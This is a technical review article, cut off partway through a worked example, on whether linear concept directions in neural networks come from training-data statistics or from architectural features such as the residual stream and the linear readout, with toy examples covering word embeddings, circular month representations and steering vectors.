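# Why neural networks represent concepts as linear directions: training data or architecture, and what each explanation predicts for new designs

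## What a linear representation is, and which parts of a network might produce it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and computes another. The list a layer produces for one input is an activation vector. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, from hundreds in small language models to tens of thousands in large ones. Training sets the arithmetic inside each layer, and engineers don't assign meanings to the entries. Yet researchers have repeatedly found that concepts such as the sentiment of a film review or the latitude of a city vary along straight lines in this space. They can often read such a concept from a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding one fixed vector.

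Why neural networks represent concepts as linear directions is an open question, since their layers are highly non-linear. One explanation is that the directions reflect statistical patterns in the training data that any capable model would pick up. Another is that they result from the network's architecture. If the architecture is responsible, methods that rely on concept directions could fail on new designs.

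### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each word.

| Word | Activation vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | −1 |
| woman | (3, 1) | 2 |
| king | (4, 5) | −1 |
| queen | (6, 4) | 2 |

The step from "man" to "woman" is (2, −1), and so is the step from "king" to "queen". This shared step is the concept direction for gender, the vector along which gender varies. The direction for royalty is (3, 3). Neither coordinate alone identifies gender, because both are higher for royals, but the difference between the coordinates does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers noticed such parallel steps in 2013 in the word vectors of a recurrent language model.

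The last column of the table is the output of a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained on a model's frozen activations to predict a concept. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced the tool and reported that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

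A concept activation vector extends the idea to concepts that were not explicitly part of training. To find one, an analyst gathers examples of the concept and random examples, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presented the method, mainly for image classifiers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with the question of whether the concept "woman" mattered when a model labelled a picture "doctor".

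Steering adds a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs, which changes the concept rather than reading it. Adding (2, −1) to the vector for "king" gives (6, 4), the vector for "queen". In real models, researchers often estimate the direction as the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting classes, a method described in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama 2-7B-Chat, and found it effective on average but unreliable for many behaviours. It worked better where the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the direction.

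The toy example also shows why reading a concept and changing it need separate treatment. The probe's weights are (1, −1), while the concept direction is (2, −1). Adding one and a half times the weights to "king" gives (5.5, 3.5). The probe gives that point the same score as "queen", but the point is a sixth of a step less royal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change of coordinates turns h into Ah, a steering direction v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become the inverse transpose of A times w. Code stores both as lists of the same length, but treating one as the other requires an assumption about how to measure lengths and angles.

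### A claim about one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has spread fast. Lee and colleagues counted five papers using it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and their complaint is that these papers often test different things. They propose a definition that fixes a model, a layer, a dataset D and a concept, where specifying the concept includes its correct labels y(x), a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept has a linear representation there if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

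average over D of error(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x at the chosen layer. If the error is the share of wrong answers, the condition simply says that a linear probe can reach an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.

Changing any one of the four items can reverse the conclusion. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%, even though the activations were unchanged. The result also depends on the dataset. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% of a larger one.

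That condition covers only what the survey calls the formation of a representation, meaning whether the concept can be read. Use is a further claim, that the model's later computation depends on the representation. To test use, researchers alter the representation and check whether the output changes as it would if the concept had changed. Even an accurate probe cannot establish use, because a model may contain information that its later computation does not depend on. The term linear representation applies if a linear function of the activations at a stated layer can read the concept, or if adding a fixed vector there can change it.

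Lewis Smith distinguished two forms of the hypothesis in 2024. The strong form holds that all the concepts a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form holds that some are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, finds support for the weak form in the success of probes and steering, but also substantial evidence that other representations are not linear. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". The objection has force, and it means that a good explanation should account for why a particular concept becomes linear at a particular layer, not merely for the fact that linear concepts exist.

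### Circles and other exceptions

The best-known exception is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place in calendar order around a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after a suitable linear projection onto a plane, day number a sits near the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). Months form a similar circle. The paper calls such a feature irreducible when no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. By that standard, latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, while the two coordinates of a weekday form a single feature.

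A circular representation of the days of the week is linear in some senses but not others. The circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can extract it, and a seven-way linear probe can identify the day because the days sit at the corners of a heptagon. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector represents "one day later".

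A model can also form the circle of weekdays without using it to do weekday arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation for the starting day to another point on the circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

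Later work found a smaller role for the circle, even in models that can do the sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" Around layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 with the machinery it uses for ordinary addition, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of months. When the researchers copied that intermediate state into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Probes detected no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model thus stores the starting month on a circle but does the arithmetic elsewhere.

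The circle also does not seem to work as a continuous variable. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) shifted Llama-3.1-8B's weekday activations halfway towards the next or previous day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a shift of equal size along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave as seven separate states arranged in a ring. Their test of which points are meaningful relies partly on low sensitivity to small changes, which nobody can fully explain, but the steering result does not depend on that test.

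Other exceptions include spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and, in one recurrent network, concentric shells for the position of a token. A token is the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. Together with the circles, these exceptions count heavily against the strong form. They also show that trained networks can store and use information in other shapes, so the many concepts that do follow single directions need explaining.

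### The parts of a network

The explanations concern a few pieces of network design. Write hₗ for the activation vector that enters layer l, and fₗ for the non-linear function that the layer computes. In a plain network each layer replaces the vector it receives:

hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ)

With a residual connection, also called a skip connection or identity shortcut, the layer adds its result to what it received:

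hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Over many layers, this produces a running sum of the input's embedding (its first vector) and every layer's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Addition does not make the network as a whole linear. As the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses, a vector added at one layer changes the input to every later fₗ, and therefore the outputs of those layers.

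At the end of most networks sits a linear readout, which turns the last activation vector h into one score per class or per token:

scores = W h

Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, like the output of a probe. In language models, W is called the unembedding, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Four families of network combine these pieces in different ways:

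- A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so that each activation in its early layers depends on a local patch.
- A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and computes a new state from the old state and the latest input.
- A state-space model, such as Mamba, also carries past context in a fixed-size state, which it updates by a rule that is linear in the state.
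- A transformer, the design behind most large language models, uses attention to move information directly between positions in the text, and adds the output of every layer to a residual stream.

### Data, architecture and the training objective

According to the data view, concept directions come from statistical structure in the training data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the geometry comes from regularities in language. For example, how often two months appear together depends on the interval between them. Their account covers circles as well as the straight lines from which a probe can read a city's latitude, which gives it an advantage over any theory that predicts only lines. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different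 networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". Convergence would fit the data view well, but two models could agree on how similar things are without either representing each concept as a single direction.

On the architecture view, the network's own linear parts impose the directions. Elhage and colleagues describe the transformer's residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", because layers read from it and write to it through matrices. They add that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the image networks that made residual connections standard, apply non-linear functions to their stream or whenever a layer reads from it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, go further and claim that linear representation is necessary. Training settles how a model learns its representations, they write, while "architecture constrains *what form*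 they must take". Their central theorem guarantees a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Showing that a concept has a single direction takes further argument, so the theorem is compatible with concepts that are represented as circles.

The architecture view combines two causes, residual connections and a linear output layer, but a network can have one without the other. For example, a convolutional classifier without residual connections still ends in a linear readout, and a transformer keeps its residual stream if engineers replace the final matrix with a small non-linear network. Saurez and colleagues list the additive residual stream and the linear output layer as separate assumptions. The argument for their theorem depends on concepts being read out linearly and doesn't require addition between layers. An experiment that removes only the residual connections therefore tests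 only one of the two causes.

A third candidate is the training objective, the quantity that training is set up to minimise. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trace linear structure to next-token prediction with cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, together with the kind of solution that tends to be reached by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps. They conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their mathematical model supports that conclusion for the residual stream, since it has no stack of layers and takes the vector for each context and each token from a lookup table. It supports the conclusion less well for the readout, because it scores a token by multiplying the token's vector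 with the context's vector, which is already a linear readout. The theory also covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network.

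## The case for the data: how word statistics produce directions

The data view's most complete theory covers word embeddings, models that store one vector per word and have no stack of layers. Researchers can calculate their vectors from a table of how often words appear near each other. The calculation predicts parallel steps for concepts such as gender and circles for concepts such as the months, and similar shapes appear inside large language models.

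### From word counts to vectors

Two words co-occur when they appear close together, for example within 16 words of each other. Write Pᵢ for the probability that a word picked at random from a text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words landed on the page independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures the departure from independence:

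PMI(i, j) = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Suppose "ski" and "December" each make up one word in a thousand. The pair would occur by chance once per million pairs. If it occurs four times per million, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published the embedding method word2vec in 2013. It learns its vectors from pairs of words. When two words appear near each other, training raises the dot product of their vectors, wᵢ·wⱼ, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. When two words are drawn at random, training lowers it. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the ideal dot products are essentially the PMI values. But a model with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions can't reproduce the whole table of PMI values, and it remained unclear which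 approximation word2vec learns.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close relative of word2vec. They simplified the training objective in a way that is accurate while the dot products are small, and they weighted the word pairs so that all count equally. Training then minimises

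sum over all i and j of (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

where M is a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is a bounded version of PMI. It stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together. For "ski" and "December", M is 1.2 and PMI is 1.39.

The solution depends on the eigenmodes of M. An eigenmode is a list of scores, one per word, that changes only by a scale factor when multiplied by M. The scale factor is the eigenvalue, and a mode with a large eigenvalue accounts for much of the table. The best d-dimensional vectors use the d modes with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate of a word is its score in one mode times the square root of that mode's eigenvalue. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution, because their dot products stay the same.

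The model learns these modes one at a time, strongest first, and a mode with twice the eigenvalue emerges in roughly half the time. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the three strongest modes corresponded to biography, government and geography. The simplified model solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec, and its modes looked much like word2vec's. Factorising M directly, without training, gave 66.3%. Factorising PMI in the same way gave only 8.4%, because the approximation uses its capacity to fit the extreme values of pairs that rarely co-occur.

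### Four words and two attributes

A table with four words is enough to show where a concept direction comes from. Give each word a royalty score r, which is +1 for royals and −1 for commoners, and a gender score g, which is +1 for female and −1 for male. Suppose words that share an attribute co-occur more than chance would predict, so that

Mᵢⱼ = a·rᵢ·rⱼ + b·gᵢ·gⱼ

with a and b both positive. The entry for "king" and "queen" is then a − b, and the entry for "king" and "woman" is −a − b. The r scores form one eigenmode and the g scores form the other, with eigenvalues 4a and 4b. Each word's embedding is therefore (√a·r, √b·g).

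| Word | r | g | Embedding | r × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 | (√a, −√b) | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | (√a, √b) | +1 |
| man | −1 | −1 | (−√a, −√b) | +1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 | (−√a, √b) | −1 |

The first coordinate of king − man + woman is √a + √a − √a = √a, and the second is −√b + √b + √b = √b. These are exactly the coordinates of "queen". The training objective has no term for gender, but the step from male to female is (0, 2√b) for both commoners and royals.

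Analogies are exact only if the two attributes act separately. Adding an interaction term, c·rᵢ·gᵢ·rⱼ·gⱼ, gives the embedding a third coordinate, √c·r·g. In that coordinate, king − man + woman is −3√c and "queen" is +√c, so the analogy misses by 4√c. If c exceeds b/3, the result is closer to "king" than to "queen".

With the interaction, a linear probe can still read gender perfectly from the second coordinate, but the gender steps are no longer parallel. The step from "man" to "woman" is now (0, 2√b, −2√c), and the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 2√b, 2√c). Their average, (0, 2√b, 0), still points along the gender direction, which may be part of why averaging over many examples helps when researchers estimate steering vectors.

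Why should the interaction be small in real text? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace this to the logarithm in PMI. They describe each word by a list of binary attributes and assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of co-occurrence independently of the others. With two equally common attributes of strengths s and t, the ratio inside the logarithm is

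Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ = (1 + s·rᵢ·rⱼ)(1 + t·gᵢ·gⱼ)

Multiplying this out produces an interaction term of size st. Taking the logarithm first turns the product into a sum. Because rᵢ·rⱼ can only be +1 or −1, log(1 + s·rᵢ·rⱼ) is a constant plus a multiple of rᵢ·rⱼ, and the interaction disappears. If s = t = ½, an embedding of the raw ratios has b = ½ and c = ¼, so the analogy lands nearer to "king" than to "queen". An embedding of PMI has c = 0, and the analogy is exact. The bounded matrix M only approximates PMI, but it reduces c to about 0.035, small enough that the analogy lands nearer to "queen" than to "king".

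Wikipedia text behaves much as this model predicts. On 19,544 analogies in 13 families, Korchinski and colleagues got better results from the logarithm of the ratios than from the ratios themselves, and accuracy levelled off at a high value as they added dimensions. In a simulation of the model with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after they discarded 85% of the possible words and added noise to the table.

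Earlier mathematical work had stated the condition under which an analogy should hold, but not why text would meet that condition. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proved that, if the vectors reproduce the table exactly, an analogy holds across a set of word pairs only when a shifted form of PMI is the same for every pair. Independent attributes would explain why text often meets this condition.

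Actual word pairs are messier than the four-word example because real attributes are not fully independent and words such as "bank" have several meanings. When Karkada and colleagues compared about 30 differences of the same kind, such as "went" minus "going", they found one shared vector plus noise specific to each pair. A handful of strong modes supplied most of the shared vector. Adding weaker modes sharpened it at first but later added more noise than signal. Analogies worked better for concepts with a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

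Unlike the linear representation hypothesis alone, the data view predicts which concepts will have clean directions. They should be the ones that shift co-occurrence across many words in roughly the same way, whatever the words' other attributes.

### Circles, timelines and maps

Binary attributes can't describe months and years, which don't divide into two kinds. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues instead describe each word by its position on a calendar, a timeline or a map. Their central assumption, translation symmetry, is that how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between their positions. January and February should then co-occur about as strongly as June and July.

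Four seasons show why this produces a circle. Let the entry of M be p for a season with itself, q for neighbouring seasons and u for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the score lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenmodes with eigenvalue p − u. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a common scale, so the seasons are evenly spaced on a circle. This pair has a larger eigenvalue than the alternating mode (1, −1, 1, −1) whenever neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. The only other mode gives every season the same score, so it doesn't affect the shape.

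With twelve months the modes are sine and cosine waves. A month at angle θ on the calendar has the coordinates

(A₁ cos θ, A₁ sin θ, A₂ cos 2θ, A₂ sin 2θ, …)

On Wikipedia, the normalised co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the amplitudes A₁, A₂ and so on shrink steadily. The first two coordinates form the circle that Engels and colleagues found in language models. The next wave bends the circle into a saddle, nicknamed the Pringle. The theory predicts where the points lie but does not imply that the positions between them mean anything, so it is compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that weekdays act as separate states.

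Because historical years don't wrap around, the same method predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found that curve in Wikipedia embeddings, with kinks at the years of the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that distance in time no longer determines co-occurrence for those years. The kinks therefore reflect an irregularity in the text and would be hard to attribute to the architecture.

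The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a date from a curve. Waves of different frequencies approximate a straight ramp when added in the right proportions, and the probe's weights set those proportions. If the probe uses r components and the concept has D dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Time has one dimension and geography has two, so a map needs more components than a timeline for the same precision.

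The same approach works for taxonomies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) assumes that words co-occur less often the farther apart they are in WordNet, a database that sorts words into ever narrower categories. Under that assumption, the strongest modes separate broad categories and weaker modes separate finer ones. The paper confirms this pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding of Google's Gemma models. It concludes that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which would explain how GPT-2 can have a circle of weekdays that it barely uses.

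### Erasing the months' own statistics

The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the co-occurrences between months. If the circle reflects how often months co-occur, this should have destroyed it. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes those entries of M zero, and left the other entries alone. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months were still in the right order around the circle, and the dot products between their embeddings came close to the erased values.

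The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so a month's place in the year can be recovered from how often it appears with words like these. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. In the mathematical model, the eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries (12 × 12), so the edit hardly matters when the vocabulary is large.

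Removing actual sentences would be a somewhat harsher test, since it would also delete any "ski" or "beach" in them. Korchinski and colleagues cite a similar 2020 experiment on analogies, in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed the word pairs behind an analogy, such as "king" and "queen", from the training text and found that the analogy persisted.

These results support the data view but make it harder to test. They show that a direction or circle can come from the statistics of a whole vocabulary rather than a few revealing sentences. So if filtering the text fails to remove a concept, that is only weak evidence against the data view, unless the filter also covered the many other words that carry the same information. The circle's survival also depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words could store the erased entries as zeros, and nothing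 would then make the circle reappear.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the argument from the calendar's symmetry to any finite group of symmetries, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. If the symmetries in a group leave the co-occurrence statistics of a set of words unchanged, the embeddings of those words must be built from functions that mathematicians already know how to write down for that group. For the months, these functions are sine and cosine waves.

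Their first new case is music, where they counted how often each pair of the 24 major and minor chords appears close together in Bach's 371 chorales. Transposition shifts every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion mirrors a chord, which swaps major and minor. A table of chord pairs forced to be unchanged by both operations needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table. The theory then predicts that the chord embeddings form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, arranged in the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The same circles appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

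Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In their other new case, Storan and colleagues predicted that this sphere would be only the strongest layer of the pattern, and that the weaker layers would be finer waves over its surface. They found these waves in the expected order in five of seven models. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the spherical positions matched the real sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

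They then looked for the same sphere in text. Four star guides, with 131,000 tokens between them, gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times larger showed no detectable link between co-occurrence and position in the sky. The researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences tracked the positions of the stars, which makes the match weaker evidence. A simulation suggested that a collection 32 to 64 times larger would show the sphere as clearly as the language model does, and a model of that size could plausibly have seen that much stargazing text.

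### How often a fact must appear

The theories so far cover single words. Language models also represent relations between words, such as which instrument a musician plays. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the training data to examine why models represent some of these relations linearly and not others.

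Their measure starts with a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation vector for the subject, "Miles Davis", at a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model produces "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map plus an offset, Ws + b, approximates the computation for nearly every subject. They estimated W from eight examples per relation, by averaging how o responds to small changes in s. They then used the map to edit the vector for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score, and they counted relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

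They tested 24 factual relations in three transformers whose training text is public, counting how often subject and object appeared together. For the two OLMo models they did this at eight points during training, which meant searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. Relations reliably became linear above a certain average count:

| Model | Training text | Average co-occurrences needed |
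|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | The Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 |

Whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training made no difference. Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Measures of linearity can also be used to estimate frequency. A statistical model fitted to OLMo did this for terms in GPT-J's training text and was within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% using the language model's confidence in its answers.

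Models recall common facts more accurately, and accuracy correlates with causality, which could explain why frequency matters. But accuracy can be high even when causality is low. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, though the average star-constellation pair appeared together only about 21 times in the training text, and the relation's causality was only 44%. The model evidently retrieves these rare facts in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

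Merullo and colleagues offer the best evidence in full-sized language models that data determine *which* relations become linear. Each model uses the same architecture for every relation, so architecture can't explain why some relations become linear and others don't. It may still be what makes linearity possible, since all three models have a residual stream and a linear readout. The frequency threshold also depends on more than the text, since OLMo-1B needed about four times as many examples as OLMo-7B. And because nobody altered the counts, something else correlated with frequency could be responsible.

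### The dot product inside the theory

The theories of word embeddings all assume a model that scores two words by the dot product of their vectors, so they build in a linear readout, as the theory of Jiang and colleagues does. A defender of the architecture view can object that the linearity was there from the start. The dot product turns the table of word statistics supplied by the data into directions.

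The four words from the earlier example show that the objection is sound in principle. Suppose "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a small non-linear network takes two positions and returns a score. The network can reproduce the table perfectly because there are only 16 entries to fit. But the genders alternate along the line, so no linear probe can separate them, and gender has no direction even though the word statistics are unchanged. Gradient descent might never produce this arrangement in practice, but it still shows that word statistics do not imply linear directions without some assumption about how the model uses its vectors.

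Even with dot products, the data don't fully determine the geometry of the word vectors. Word2vec normally keeps two vectors for each word, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is part of the context. As with steering directions and probe weights, if you change the coordinates of one set and make a matching change to the other, every score stays the same. Linear probes work as well as before, but lengths and angles change, and a circle can become an ellipse. To predict a circle, Karkada and colleagues have to assume a particular kind of random starting point for training.

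A model with a non-linear output partly answers the objection. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage into 1,000 numbers, and then to reconstruct the list. The network's last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The months formed a circle here too, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they accompany. But the ReLU acts on scores that are still weighted sums of those 1,000 numbers, so the experiment only relaxes the assumption of a linear readout.

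A result in the same paper counts against a simple version of the data view. Prieto and colleagues gave their network 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the correlations the same. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, the network put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With 12, each feature had its own axis. On real text, words clustered by meaning when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, and the clusters weakened when it had more dimensions. Data statistics therefore shape the geometry most when dimensions are limited or large weights are penalised.

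### How far the match with language models reaches

The main reply to the objection is that the predictions hold in models much more complicated than the ones the theory describes. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its residual stream. The theory covers none of the 26 layers of attention and non-linear functions between this model's word vectors and its output. The months still formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the 48 contiguous US states varied in the slow waves that a model based only on distance predicts. EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns sentences into vectors, gave a similar map of the states.

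Two findings suggest this is more than a coincidence. Earlier studies found that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns, so later learning may build on a geometry that is already in place. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention over a whole body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence, so each layer may, on average, preserve or reinforce the structure that co-occurrence created.

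A network can use context to resolve a word's ambiguity, which a fixed table of word pairs can't do. In word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle formed by the months because it is also a verb. When Gemma is given the word alone, "May" stays out of place at every layer. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the distortion fades as the activations pass through the network. A theory of co-occurrence predicts the circle, but not the computation that moves "May" onto it.

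Some of the matches are also less direct than others. The predictions for Wikipedia embeddings start from word counts in the text, but for ChordBERT and Mistral, Storan and colleagues had to use similarities among the model's own activations instead. Those comparisons confirm that the activations have the right symmetry and the shapes that go with it, but they can't establish that the symmetry came from the training text.

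The reply is weakest on the readout. Gemma also has a residual stream and ends in an unembedding matrix, so it too scores each token with a dot product. Extensions of the theory to next-token prediction have the same problem. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives concepts as the principal components of training-data statistics, and *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) predicts that prompts with the same answer should have similar final vectors. Three language models showed this pattern on questions about mixing colours. Their vectors for "orange is a mix of red and" and "green is a mix of blue and" were relatively alike, and the answer to both is yellow, but a linear readout would favour that similarity anyway.

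Karkada and colleagues suggest from their results that the geometry follows "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles". The evidence is good for the particular shape a concept takes, whether a line, a circle or a map, because the same shapes appear in a shallow embedding and a deep transformer, and even their flaws follow the statistics of the text. The claim goes too far for linearity itself, since both kinds of model score words with dot products. Agreement between other architectures would help only if some of them lacked a linear readout. A more direct test would be to train networks with different readouts on the same text, then alter the text while keeping the networks fixed, as some experiments on number embeddings have done.

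## The case for the additive residual stream

Word2vec produces concept directions without any layers, so a residual stream can't be necessary for them in general. But in a deep network, activations pass through dozens of non-linear layers, any of which could bend a direction or store the concept in a new form. Defenders of the architecture view argue that directions persist because each layer adds to the activation vector instead of replacing it. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the residual form "is what makes activation steering possible", since it carries an added vector forward to every later layer.

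### Reading, writing and virtual weights

The argument of Elhage and colleagues starts with how a layer connects to the stream. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function σ to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + W_out σ(W_in hₗ)

They call the first multiplication reading and the second writing. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, using several attention heads in parallel.

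If e is the embedding and mₗ is the vector that layer l adds, the final activation vector is a plain sum:

h = e + m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L

With a linear readout, the score of a token whose readout vector is u splits in the same way:

score = u·e + u·m₁ + u·m₂ + … + u·m_L

The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever layer 2 writes is still there at layer 9 unless a layer in between removes it. Multiplying layer 9's reading matrix by layer 2's writing matrix gives the strength of the connection between the two layers, as if they were adjacent. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

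They found such a connection in a transformer with two attention layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's stream. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's score. For example, once "Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model can complete the name from its first fragment.

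The term u·e connects this argument to the data view. It scores the next token from the current token alone, so at best it approximates how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues compare it to the factorised tables of word statistics behind word embeddings. The stream therefore gives those statistics a direct route to the output, however many layers the network has.

### One score, three layers

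Suppose the stream holds three numbers and the network is scoring "herself" as the next word after "the queen". The readout vector for "herself" is (1, 2, 0). Each layer has one neuron, which reads a number from the stream, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative. The layer then multiplies its writing vector by that output and adds the product to the stream.

| Source | Neuron's output | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Share of score |
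|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "queen" | | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
| Layer 1 | third number = 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Layer 2 | third number − 1 = 1 | (0, 1, −1) | (3, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Layer 3 | first number − 2 = 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 3, 1) | 4 |

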